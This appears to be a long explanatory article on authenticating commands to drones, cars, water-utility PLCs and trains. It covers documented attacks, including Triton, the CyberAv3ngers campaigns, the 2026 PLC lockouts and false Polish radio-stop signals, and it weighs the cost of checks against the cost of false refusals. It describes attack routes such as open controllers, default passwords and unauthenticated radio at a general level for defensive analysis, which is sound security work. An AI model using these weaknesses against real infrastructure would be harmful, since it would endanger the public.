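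A drone is probably most exposed to replayed commands just after it starts, when its clock may not yet be set. MAVLink recommends saving the timestamp to permanent storage, ideally at least once a minute. PX4, an open-source autopilot that many manufacturers build on, saves it when the owner sets a key and again if the drone is shut down properly. But PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* notes that most users turn a drone off by pulling out the battery. The saved time may then be months old, and the drone might accept an old recorded command until it gets the correct time from GPS or a genuine message.

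The signature also does not show which device sent a command. The ground station, the autopilot and an onboard camera may all hold the same key, so any of them can impersonate the others. An attacker who steals the camera could therefore gain the same power as one who steals the ground station. This resembles the Logix problem, but on a smaller scale because each owner can choose a different key.

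### Why signing is often off

MAVLink signing is optional. Until somebody installs a key, PX4 sends unsigned messages and accepts every message it receives. According to PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments*, MAVLink leaves links open by default to make development and testing easier, and manufacturers are responsible for securing the drones they sell. On an unsecured link, anybody within range could start the motors, replace the route or make the drone crash.

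*ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), an advisory issued in March by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, classifies this default as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026), shows 9.3 on a newer scale. Both scores apply to a drone with an open link and would be much too high for one behind a well-encrypted radio. CISA had received no reports of attackers exploiting the flaw.

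The advisory repeats PX4's recommendation to sign messages on every link except USB. According to PX4's current instructions, however, the autopilot also requires signatures on USB once a key is installed.

PX4 was slow to adopt message signing partly because some developers preferred to encrypt the connection. In the project's forum thread *Message Signing In PX4*, a user called John asked why proposals to add signing had not progressed, and Dagar suggested encryption instead. This is a reasonable alternative because an encrypted link can authenticate everything that passes over it and, unlike signing, also hides the content. Experts have also reviewed the standard encryption methods, whereas PX4's own implementation of signing has not been audited.

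Signing can also stop legitimate equipment from working together. In a forum thread titled *Mavlink signing / autopilot doesn't pass on signed broadcast messages from onboard computers*, a user of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, reported that the ground station and an onboard computer stopped receiving each other's messages when signing was on, even though all the devices had the same key. It is unclear from one report how common the problem is, but an owner who runs into it before a flight may well turn signing off.

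Installing the key is also risky. ArduPilot's *Packet Signing* warns that one common tool sends the key to the vehicle unencrypted, so owners should install it over a secure connection. In PX4, a message that changes the key must be signed with the old one, but there is no old key when the first is installed, so whoever reaches an unprotected drone first can install a key and lock out its owner.

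An owner who has lost the key needs physical access to the drone, usually to remove the memory card that stores the key. PX4's developers deliberately provide no way to recover from this by radio, because an attacker could use it too. Anyone who can open the drone can switch signing off, so the protection depends on restricting physical access, as it does with the PLC's key switch.

PX4 accepts a few kinds of message without a signature, including the regular signal that shows a device is still connected, because refusing them could be more dangerous than accepting them. It also accepts unsigned warnings about nearby aircraft, but only on a link that the owner has set up for a traffic receiver. If it accepted them on every link, an attacker could report aircraft that don't exist and make the drone swerve to avoid them.

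MAVLink allows a ground station to display the position of a lost drone whose key has become corrupted, ideally with a symbol marking the information as untrusted. The owner can then find the drone without any system acting on an unverified command.

### Signing software for a million cars

A digital signature can protect software updates for cars by using two keys. The manufacturer signs each update with a private key, and the cars check the signature with a public key that cannot create signatures. A single shared key would be a poor alternative because every car would need it to check an update, so somebody who took one car apart could sign updates for all the others.

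A thief could still steal the private key. Uptane, an open standard for updating vehicle software, reduces what one theft can achieve. It builds on The Update Framework, an earlier design for software in general. Uptane splits the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What it signs | What this helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid public keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | An attacker adding a key, or using one that the manufacturer has cancelled |
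| Targets | The name, size and hash of each software file | Installation of altered or invented software |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the Targets lists that belong together | A mixture of genuine files that do not work together |
| Timestamp | A statement of which Snapshot is the latest | An attacker hiding a new update by presenting an old one as current |

The standard also requires two separate servers, each with its own set of these roles. The Image repository stores the software, and people manage most of its operations. The Director repository is largely automatic and selects the files a particular car should install.

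To update its brakes, for example, a car's main update computer goes through the following steps:

1. It obtains the time from a secure source.
2. It checks the signed lists from the Director, including their version numbers and expiry dates.
3. It checks the corresponding lists from the Image repository.
4. It confirms that both servers give the same size and hash for the brake software.
5. It downloads the software and confirms that the file matches.

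An attacker who controls only the Director can ask the car to install a file, but the car will refuse any file that the Image repository has not approved. Attackers therefore have to break into both servers to install software they made themselves, which is much harder. Some of the smaller computers in a car cannot do all these checks, so the standard allows them to check only the Director's Targets list. They rely on the main computer for the other checks.

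Old software is harder to reject because its signature is still valid. Suppose version 7 of the brake software has a security hole that version 8 closes. An attacker might try to reinstall version 7 and use the hole. Uptane prevents this by having the car record the version number of each list it accepts and reject any list with a lower number. Manufacturers can also give each software file a release counter, which the car checks in the same way.

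This protection can make drivers wait longer for a fix. If version 8 turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer cannot just send version 7 again. It has to reissue the old software under a higher version number, with new signatures.

A correctly signed update may still arrive at the wrong moment. Uptane recommends installing updates only when conditions are suitable, such as when the car is parked. Authorisation depends on these conditions as well as on a valid signature.

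### Two keys out of three

Uptane lets a manufacturer require several signatures for a role. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each hold one Root key, and a new Root list needs signatures from any two of them. If a thief steals Ana's key and signs a list containing the thief's own keys, the car rejects the list because it has only one valid signature. Signing twice with Ana's key does not help, because the signatures must come from different keys.

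Ben and Chloe can then replace the stolen key by signing a new list that removes Ana's old key and adds a new one. Uptane requires the new list to have enough signatures from keys on the old list and enough from keys on the new one. Ben's and Chloe's keys appear on both, so their two signatures meet both requirements. Once a car has accepted the new list, it no longer accepts signatures made with the stolen key.

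The arrangement also allows for absences. With the illustrative rates from earlier, suppose that each key is unavailable 1% of the time (*r*) and that an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining it (*a*). If these events are independent, then for any two keys out of three

false refusal = 3*r*²(1 − *r*) + *r*³  and  false acceptance = 3*a*²(1 − *a*) + *a*³.

| Signatures required | False refusal | False acceptance |
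|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two keys | 2% | 1% |
| Either of two keys | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three keys | 0.03% | 2.8% |

Requiring two keys out of three improves on a single key on both counts, which neither two-key rule does. However, it needs a third key and a third person to look after it.

The improvement depends on storing the keys separately. If Ana, Ben and Chloe keep theirs in the same safe, a burglar may get all three at once. The manufacturer also has to act quickly after a theft, because a thief who has Ana's key needs only one of the other two to forge a list. The chance of getting at least one of them is 19%.

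The arrangement fails if too many keys are lost. If the thief has taken the only copy of Ana's key and Ben then loses his, Chloe cannot sign a new list alone. The manufacturer might then have to bring the cars into workshops to install new keys.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature proves that someone used a key, but not that the key's owner understood the message. If malicious software on an engineer's computer inserts an extra instruction into a program before the engineer signs it, the signature will still be valid. Uptane explicitly does not cover malware inside a trusted package or tampering with the systems that build the software.

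A signature also does not prove that its owner acted freely. An engineer who signs because someone is threatening their family produces the same signature as one who signs willingly. It helps to require a second, independent signer, as in dual approval, but the same false report could mislead both.

A command can also be genuine and freely given but still unwise. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework*, traced how ArduPilot turns commands into motor movements. They argue that legitimate-looking commands can cause unsafe flight without any flaw in the software, because the autopilot generally assumes that its commands and sensor readings are trustworthy. Signing would block commands from strangers but not harmful commands from somebody who holds the key. Similarly, a language-model agent that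 can verify who wrote an email must still decide whether to follow the instructions in it.

Limits like those that catch typing errors in setpoints can also help in these cases. ArduPilot, for instance, caps how sharply a drone may accelerate. At the pumping station, a maximum stop level for the tank would protect against an engineer who was deceived or under threat, as long as the engineer's key could not also change that maximum.

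## What happens when attackers use the normal route for changes?

Engineers change a PLC's program by connecting to it with the manufacturer's software and loading a new program. If the controller accepts programs from anyone who can reach it, an intruder can load one too, without finding a flaw in the controller's software. Attackers relied mainly on ordinary functions like this against US water systems in 2023 and 2026. An earlier attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia also depended on such a function.

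### Triton: a safety controller left in program mode

In 2017 intruders reached the Saudi plant's safety controllers through its network. A safety controller is separate from the PLCs that run a plant, and it shuts equipment down if measurements such as pressure or temperature become dangerous. This plant used Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric.

Triconex controllers have a key switch similar to Rockwell's, and somebody had left it in program mode, which lets the controllers accept new code over the network. The intruders took over a computer that engineers used to program the controllers and ran malware, later named Triton, on it. According to FireEye, the US security company that investigated, the malware sent its commands in the same format as the engineers' own software.

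From there the intruders could have shut the plant down whenever they liked. They could also have rewritten the safety logic so that the controllers would not respond to a dangerous pressure. The second change might have gone unnoticed, because a safety controller does nothing visible until something else goes wrong.

The intruders were discovered because the plant stopped. Each Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and check one another. In August 2017 one of these checks failed after the intruders loaded their code, so the controllers went into their safe state and tripped the plant. FireEye thought the intruders had caused the shutdown by accident. The plant had also tripped in June, but nobody recognised an intrusion then.

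Triton did exploit one software flaw, in the controller's firmware. Once installed, its code used the flaw to gain deeper access, which was meant to let the intruders keep changing the controller whatever the position of the key. But the controller had to be in program mode for them to install the code. US authorities later blamed a Russian state research institute and charged one of its employees.

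### The makers' own software

The Iranian-affiliated group described in joint advisory AA26-097A rented servers abroad, ran the PLC makers' own programming software on them and connected to PLCs that anyone on the internet could reach, so it did not have to write software that imitated an engineer's. The FBI and its partner agencies say the group has disrupted controllers in US water, energy and local government organisations since at least March 2026.

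The FBI and its partners had confirmed attacks only on Rockwell controllers when they first published the advisory in April. The July update added Schneider Electric and Siemens. That range suggests the group was looking for any controller left open, and the agencies call the targeting opportunistic. They describe the affected PLCs as misconfigured and say the advisory does not highlight a new vulnerability.

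An old vulnerability may have helped the attackers in some cases. The April version referred Rockwell's customers to the company's notice about the Logix flaw, which lets other software impersonate Rockwell's. However, an intruder who already has Rockwell's software does not need to impersonate it.

After connecting, the group copied the project file, which holds a PLC's program and configuration. This file can show an outsider what equipment the PLC runs and which limits protect that equipment. The group then changed or deleted parts of the program.

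The FBI found that one victim's altered file kept the working ladder logic, the diagram-like code in which engineers write many PLC programs, but added logic that overrode the instructions that keep the process within safe limits. An equivalent change at the pumping station described earlier would still let the pump start at 2 metres and stop at 4, but would disable the cut-off that protects it from running dry. The town would get its water as usual until the chamber ran low.

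The agencies also found false data on operators' screens and changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that operators could see normal displays and receive no alerts while the process became unsafe.

Some of the changes were in reusable modules, which Rockwell calls Add-On Instructions. An engineer might write one module for starting a pump safely and use it for ten pumps. Changing that module affects all ten, but someone who reads only the main program won't see the change.

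### How the 2023 campaign compares

The advisory links this activity to a cruder campaign from November 2023. People using the name CyberAv3ngers, whom the US government ties to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, broke into PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics, including at least 75 in the United States. *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) reports that the devices were exposed to the internet and still had their default passwords.

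Those attackers wanted people to notice. According to a later FBI account, they left a message on the controllers' screens declaring all Israeli-made equipment a legal target. They also reportedly shut down a pump on a drinking water line in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania (Sophos, *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*).

The Unitronics attackers replaced the valid program with their own, but the 2026 project file preserved the parts that kept the equipment working. A utility can recognise a defaced screen at once, but it may need a line-by-line comparison to find a disabled alarm. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes the same shift from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls.

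The 2023 attackers logged in with the default password, as an owner would, and the owner could have stopped them by choosing a new one. Whether they used a "flaw" is partly a matter of definition. The default password did receive its own number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities two weeks after the Aliquippa attack.

### July 2026: locked out of the pumps

The next attacks required even less knowledge of the equipment. On 26 and 27 July, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, and utilities in other states soon reported similar problems. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on 30 July, describes attacks on two small Rockwell controllers, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400.

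The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses, turned on password protection and set their own passwords. After an address change, the control room's software can't reach the controller at its old address, and the password keeps engineers from changing the address back. At least one organisation also found altered programs at several sites.

A PLC can keep running its program after a lockout, so losing contact with it does not always stop the water. The FBI says the effects depended on:

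- the model of the controller,
- whether it controlled equipment or only monitored it, and what that equipment did, and
- whether staff could switch to manual operation.

Utilities reported lost pressure and flooding. The notice does not explain how an address change caused either, but the pumping station illustrates one possibility. Suppose a second PLC at the tank on the hill reports the water level to the PLC that runs the pump. If an attacker changes the tank PLC's address, the readings stop arriving. The pump might then keep running until the tank overflows or, if it was already off, stay off while the town empties the tank. A well-written program stops the pump or raises an alarm when readings go missing, but not every program does this.

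Low pressure is also a health risk, because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. One such notice followed a disruption at a pumping station in Clayton County, Georgia, according to the Vietnamese news report *Tin tặc nhắm vào hơn 100 cơ sở cấp nước Mỹ* (Báo Mới). Minnesota state officials said the attacks had not affected the safety of drinking water.

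### How many systems, and who did it?

The published counts measure different things. Minnesota's comes from the state's IT agency, as reported in SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*. CISA gave the first federal total in late August, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. The EPA's figure appears in RedState's *IT Breach at New Colorado Water System Adds to 100-Plus U.S. Utility Hacks* (2026). RedState is a partisan site, so the article is useful here only for the official statements it relays.

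| Published | Source | Count | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2026 | Minnesota IT Services, in SC Media | More than 30 systems in Minnesota | 26–27 July |
| 30 July 2026 | FBI and EPA | Utilities in at least 7 states | From 27 July |
| Late August 2026 | CISA, in SecureWorld | More than 100 exposed systems, with reports from at least 12 states | July |
| 19 September 2026 | EPA, in RedState | More than 100 systems in 12 states | 2026 to date |

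CISA and the EPA count the systems that attackers targeted, some of which may not have lost water or even control of a pump. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, could locate only 55 sites from public information, including nine systems in Michigan. The number of utilities with serious disruption is therefore probably well below 100, although some may not have reported what happened.

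Iran is the main suspect in the July lockouts, but the public evidence of its involvement is weaker than for the campaign in AA26-097A. Neither the FBI's notice of 30 July nor CISA's alert of the same day named an attacker. An industry memo obtained for *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) mentioned Iran but did not directly present evidence that it was responsible for the Minnesota attacks. The National Rural Water Association's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* noted that the timing coincided with the Iranian-affiliated campaign but said attribution was pending.

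Later accounts differ in how confidently they attribute the attacks to Iran. Musheno's *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (CSIS, 18 August 2026) called them Iranian and "months in the making". By 5 September, the US government had tentatively attributed them to Iran, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Cyber threats an immense and global challenge for NH's water suppliers* (2026). In November, NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* still described the link as suspected.

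The method does little to settle the question, because anyone who could find an open MicroLogix and had the right software could have set a password on it.

### A lock nobody had claimed

Password protection on the MicroLogix controllers worked as designed. A controller with no password accepted the first one it received, then rejected anyone who did not know it, including the utility's own engineers.

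Before the attack, such a controller had no password check, so staff were never wrongly refused, but any intruder could get in too. A utility might have left the password off so that any technician could get in during an emergency. That choice also allowed an attacker to take control of the controller and lock every technician out.

As with the first signing key on a drone, the controller has no earlier secret to check a first password against. It needs other evidence that the sender is the owner, such as someone pressing a button on the controller itself. A maker could also ship each unit with its own random password printed inside the cabinet.

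Some of the July victims may already have had passwords. CISA wrote that attackers had "modified" passwords, and one security executive quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems* suspected default credentials. A default password offers little protection, since an attacker can look it up and then replace it.

Owners can prevent this kind of lockout by setting a strong password before anyone else does. They then have to make sure that the night shift can find it and that staff still have it after the engineer who chose it leaves. This is extra work, but a utility can plan for it.

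### What has emerged since August

Two small Colorado water utilities suffered intrusions in August. The attackers changed pumping cycles and equipment settings, and disabled alarms and remote access, before operators regained control. State officials said water quality was unaffected. They did not identify the attackers or say whether the intrusions were connected to those elsewhere.

Also in August, the NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned of a threat to another widely used family of controllers. According to the agency's press release (NSA, 2026), attackers were using AI-generated exploitation scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, to study US controllers and prepare ways of attacking them. Attackers are therefore still pursuing software flaws.

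In the clearest new example, attackers reached refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets over the internet in October and altered defrosting settings that a shop manager could normally change. Food spoiled, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, recorded at least 15 fires, according to Báo Mới. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw in Fridge Controllers* reports that up to 700 sites were affected and that a second wave in November reached at least 12 European countries.

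ANSSI's director told the French Senate that unprotected internet connections and weak passwords were to blame for the attacks on the refrigeration controllers. Many of the controllers were old models or ran outdated firmware, and outside analysts connected the attacks to published flaws, but the director said the attackers had not used them. On 9 November investigators attributed the attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

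Unit 42's report, which followed on 30 November, attributes a sustained campaign against exposed controllers in the US and UK to CyberAv3ngers. According to IntelFusions' summary of the report, *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), the group spent 18 months assembling rented servers with commercial engineering software and needed no custom malware. Unit 42 thought the group probably connected through standard engineering software, so its traffic could look like authorised work.

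This makes attacks hard to detect if a utility looks only for malicious software. The FBI and its partners advise watching for commands that change a controller's mode or program. At the utility with 40 stations and two program changes a year at each, legitimate changes would trigger 80 alerts a year, fewer than two a week. Staff could check each one against the list of planned jobs. An alert with no matching job would justify an immediate visit to the station, even if the traffic looked normal.

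### Can a small utility follow the advice?

The agencies' first remedy is to take PLCs off the public internet. Doing so would have blocked the direct route in the Unitronics, project-file and July attacks, though not in Triton, where the intruders came through the plant's own network. It also protects controllers that have no password or cannot support a strong one.

Small utilities connected their equipment for good reasons. In Concord, New Hampshire, remote and automated operation lets the treatment plant run with less than half the staff it would otherwise need. If such a utility disconnected its equipment to prevent an attack that might never happen, it would be short of staff every day.

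The agencies recommend sending necessary remote access through a gateway and requiring a second proof of identity from anyone connecting from outside. Where a station depends on a mobile connection, they suggest options such as a private cellular network that is unreachable from the public internet. These arrangements preserve most of the convenience of remote access, but they cost money and need maintenance.

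A utility may also be unaware of some of its own connections. CISA found that attackers had used cellular modems installed by operators, suppliers or contractors, and that the utility's records and routine scans might not include these modems. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the security company Securin still found 791 MicroLogix 1400 controllers online on 17 November, almost four months after the attacks, though some may belong to other industries. Research by another company, Forescout, indicated that seven in ten exposed units used mobile networks.

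A contractor can repeat one mistake across many customers. The FBI noted similar third-party network setups at several victims, which may have let attackers reuse a method that had worked once. Because a contractor can also fix the mistake at many sites, a utility without a security specialist should probably begin by asking its contractor for a list of every modem and remote connection. The agencies also tell owners to warn their service providers, some of whom depend on internet access and may not know about the attacks.

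Keeping the key in run is easier for many small utilities than for large ones, because someone has to drive to the station to turn it, and a town with three stations has far less driving to do than a utility with 40 distant ones. A contractor can still work remotely if a local employee turns the key, waits for the new program to load and turns it back. An intruder would then need to deceive the employee as well as reach the controller.

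A phone call may no longer be enough to prevent that deception. Plants often approve out-of-hours access because someone recognises the caller's voice. One in five respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had encountered social engineering of site staff with faked audio or video, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). The employee should hang up and call the contractor back on a number already on file.

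Comparing the running program with a known good copy is the hardest remedy for a utility with no programmer. The contractor may hold the only copy and the software needed to read it. A useful comparison must also include the reusable modules and the configuration of inputs and outputs. It can detect a change only after it has been made. With a check every 30 days, an altered program would run for an average of 15 days before anyone found it. The utility should still obtain a clean copy now and keep it offline, because it will need one to restore a damaged controller.

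Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos told SC Media that the advice was technically sound but that following it could take days or weeks. Many utilities lack the time or staff to do everything at once, he said, and the Minnesota attacks suggested they might have only hours. Outside help is growing but limited. The EPA says it has given direct technical assistance to about 15,900 utilities, roughly a tenth of the number of US public drinking water systems. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) reports growing support for stricter oversight and more money.

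A small utility that cannot do everything should first disconnect its exposed controllers, then set passwords and check the programs before turning the key switches to the run position. If attackers have already locked it out of a MicroLogix 1400, it can follow Rockwell's published instructions for regaining access, but the town still needs water in the meantime. The FBI therefore tells utilities to practise manual operation. A plant like Concord's would need more than twice its usual staff to work offline, so it should arrange in advance to borrow operators from neighbouring utilities, although they may be under attack at the same time.

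## Should a stop command need proof of who sent it?

Signatures, passwords and second approvals slow down legitimate commands and sometimes block them. That is tolerable for a firmware update, but a worker whose sleeve has caught in a conveyor needs the conveyor to stop at once. Factories therefore let anyone within reach press the emergency stop, including visitors who aren't allowed to use any other control. An unnecessary stop usually means some lost production, but the worker could lose an arm if a necessary one is blocked.

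The main international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), applies this reasoning to machine design. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override everything else the machine does, in every mode, without impairing other protective functions such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire. ISO also says that nobody should have to consider the effects before pressing the button.

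Designers therefore have to make the stop safe in advance. Some machines use a magnet to hold a piece of metal in place while they cut it. If the emergency stop turned off the magnet along with the motor, the metal could fly off, so ISO notes that such magnets may have to stay on.

Anyone can press an emergency stop button without proving who they are, but there are some protections against misuse. Whoever presses it has to be in the building, where people nearby can see them and find out why they did it. A raised collar around the button can prevent accidental presses. Pressing it also usually stops only one machine. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, summarises the rule as requiring the stop to cover the entire machine unless that would itself cause hazards.

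### Stopping Polish trains by radio

A stop command sent by radio can reach a machine when nobody is beside it. *Radio-Stop nie wiadomo skąd* (2023), an article in the Polish railway magazine Z Biegiem Szyn, explains why Poland wanted such a command. In August 1980, a goods train near Otłoczyn set off without permission towards a passenger train on the same line. The traffic controllers knew the danger but had no way to stop either train, and 67 people died.

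Poland then introduced radio-stop, a signal that makes any suitably equipped train that receives it brake automatically. The system still prevents collisions. In one case reported by RMF24 (*O krok od tragedii. Dwa pociągi na tym samym torze*), two trains ended up on the same track and a traffic controller used radio-stop to halt one.

The trains do not check who sent the stop signal, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can stop those within range. Late on 25 August 2023, somebody began broadcasting it near Szczecin, in north-western Poland, while the Russian national anthem played over the railway's radios. That night's signals delayed more than 20 connections, according to Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023). Over the weekend, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in at least four regions, according to Radio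 Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023).

Police arrested two men in the eastern city of Białystok, one of them a serving police officer, but more false signals followed elsewhere. One senior official had no doubt that Russia was behind the disruption, but another, who helped coordinate the intelligence services, said no information showed this.

Poland's rail regulator had already recorded between 482 and 709 false signals a year from 2018 to 2022, according to Z Biegiem Szyn. The regulator said in its 2018 report that some came from thieves who stopped goods trains to steal fuel or gravel. The national audit office found that radio-stop had prevented 58 accidents between the start of 2012 and mid-2017. In the same period the track operator, PKP PLK, recorded 1,873 unauthorised signals, about 32 for every accident prevented.

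Most of these signals probably did little harm. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie Polskim Liniom Kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the controller and driver immediately contact each other to check whether an alarm is real, and that the trains leave within a few minutes if it is not. TVN24's *Po sygnałach radio-stop pociągi nagle stawały. Sąd łagodzi kary* reports that an appeal court in the Białystok case also found no direct danger, because the system had stopped the trains as designed. The court still sentenced one man to a year in prison and fined the other 16,000 zloty.

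Stopping a train may be more dangerous when someone chooses where it stops. *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku*, a notice from Poland's internal security agency (ABW), describes a man accused of stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year from March 2024. The agency said he had risked a large-scale disaster. Several services worked together for months to catch him.

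The lasting remedy is digital radio, which lets the railway encode the stop signal. Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), Poland's infrastructure ministry, told parliament that PKP PLK could not switch off the analogue version completely until a digital system called GSM-R was running, and that it could give no completion date. Meanwhile, PKP PLK was replacing 500 old radio sets with models that could also handle a modified analogue signal that is harder to imitate.

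GSM-R began full operation on a few lines in December 2025. PKP PLK's *Nowe odcinki z cyfrową łącznością kolejową. GSM‑R obejmuje kolejne linie w Polsce* (2026) announced an extension to about 1,500 km in total by March 2026. The ministry's plan covers about 13,800 km. Trains that run on both GSM-R and analogue lines must still obey the old signal on the analogue lines, so an attacker can still use it there.

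### The brake link on American trains

On US freight trains, a device on the last wagon sends information to the locomotive by radio and can apply the rear brakes when the locomotive sends a command. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025) warns that an attacker could send their own brake commands.

The link protects each message only with a checksum, a number calculated from the message to reveal transmission errors. Unlike the message authentication codes that drones can use, a checksum involves no secret key, so anyone who knows the method can produce a valid one. CISA says an attacker could use this flaw, listed as CVE-2025-1727, to stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The possibility of brake failure makes the flaw more serious than if it only allowed false stops.

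The rail industry had known about the weakness for about 20 years. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* gives the following history, largely from the researcher Neil Smith.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Someone first reports the weakness to the Association of American Railroads (AAR), which represents the industry |
| 2012 | Smith finds it independently and begins working with a US government security team to have it fixed |
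| 2016 | *Boston Review* publishes an article based on his findings, and the AAR disputes it |
| 2018 | Eric Reuter, another researcher, finds the weakness and presents it at a security conference |
| 2024 | Smith submits his findings to the government again |
| 2025 | CISA publishes its advisory in July, and the AAR plans replacement equipment |

Smith says the AAR wanted proof from a real railway and would not accept laboratory results. It had reason to ask for strong evidence, because tens of thousands of devices would have to be replaced. But a successful test on a working line might have caused the accident the researchers were warning about. A trial on a closed track could have settled more of the argument than laboratory results, with less risk than a test on a working line.

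The two sides also disagreed about how far an attack could spread. Smith claimed that someone could control a train's brakes from very far away and shut down the national railway. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told SecurityWeek that an attacker would need physical access to rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks less feasible. Those requirements are a good reason to doubt that an attacker could shut down the national railway, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could attack a single train.

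The railways expected to start upgrading about 25,000 locomotive devices and 45,000 rear devices in 2026. Until then, owners have few options. Siemens, one of the makers, says it plans no software fix and cannot offer a countermeasure for its products, because the weakness is in the protocol they share with other makers' devices. When CISA last revised its advisory, in September 2025, the AAR was still "pursuing" new equipment and CISA knew of no attacks. It is unclear how many devices the railways have replaced since.

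### A rule for deciding

Whether a stop command needs a check depends on how the harm the check would prevent compares with the harm it would cause. Over a year, the check is worth adding if

*a* × *b* × *C*ₐ > *g* × *f* × *C*ᵣ.

On the left, *a* is the number of attacks a year, *b* is the share of them the check would block, and *C*ₐ is the harm from one false acceptance. On the right, *g* is the number of genuine uses a year, *f* is the share of them the check would falsely refuse, and *C*ᵣ is the harm from one false refusal.

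The table applies the rule to a button on a factory machine and a radio signal that stops trains. All the figures are illustrative.

| | Local button | Radio stop |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year (*a*) | 0.01 | 5 |
| Share blocked (*b*) | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Cost of a false acceptance (*C*ₐ) | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| **Loss prevented a year** | **$180** | **$247,500** |
| Genuine uses a year (*g*) | 2 | 10 |
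| Share falsely refused (*f*) | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Cost of a refusal (*C*ᵣ) | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Loss caused a year** | **$200,000** | **$50,000** |
| Add a check? | No | Yes |

The stop button clearly should not require proof of who pressed it. Even a check that refused only one genuine press in 50,000 would do slightly more harm than good, because hardly anyone misuses the button.

The radio result is more sensitive to the refusal rate. It assumes that the controller's equipment signs the command automatically, so the check refuses only one genuine stop in 1,000. The table uses a much higher rate for machines because a person there might have to enter a code while injured or frightened. If the radio check also refused 2% of genuine stops, it would cost $1 million a year, and the railway should keep accepting unsigned stops. The check's costs and benefits are equal at about one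 refusal in 200. Before making trains reject unsigned stops, a railway should test how often signing fails in bad reception, after a radio has been replaced or when a key has expired.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends heavily on the cost of an accident, as Poland's figures show. From 2012 to mid-2017 there were about 340 unauthorised signals a year, and radio-stop prevented between 10 and 11 accidents a year. With the table's values for *b*, *f* and *C*ᵣ, a check would be worthwhile if the average false stop cost more than about $156, and even a short delay might cost that much. If every refusal led to a disaster costing $500 million, the threshold would rise to about $15,600, and a delay of a few minutes probably costs less than that.

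The rule also leaves out the cost of the check. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, Merchel put the total cost of replacing analogue radio sets with digital ones at about 200 million zloty, most of it for train companies. Spread over 20 years, that is 10 million zloty a year. There were about 565 false signals a year on average from 2018 to 2022, so preventing them would justify the expense by itself only if each one cost nearly 18,000 zloty. Digital radio has other benefits, so preventing false stops need not justify the whole expense, but the sum helps explain why the railway tolerated them for so long.

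The hardest number to estimate is *a*. Nobody has reported an attack on the American brake link, and an owner who enters zero will never find a check worthwhile. But the number can rise sharply within a weekend once people learn that an attack is easy, as the events of August 2023 suggest. In the illustrative radio case, a check prevents more harm than its refusals cause if there is more than about one attack a year. Owners should also base *C*ₐ on the place and time an attacker would choose, such as a bridge or rush hour, since an average false stop may be much less harmful.

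### When stopping is the danger

The ISO standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, and it requires that the stop create no additional hazards. On some equipment a false stop could kill someone, so a stop command there may need proof of who sent it, even though a factory stop button does not.

A false stop command to a hospital ventilator could kill the patient within minutes. Refusing a genuine one may do little harm if a nurse can disconnect the tube and ventilate the patient by hand. A remote stop command should therefore need strong proof of who sent it, if the ventilator accepts remote stops at all. Even the switch on the machine should require a deliberate second action, so that nobody turns it off by accident.

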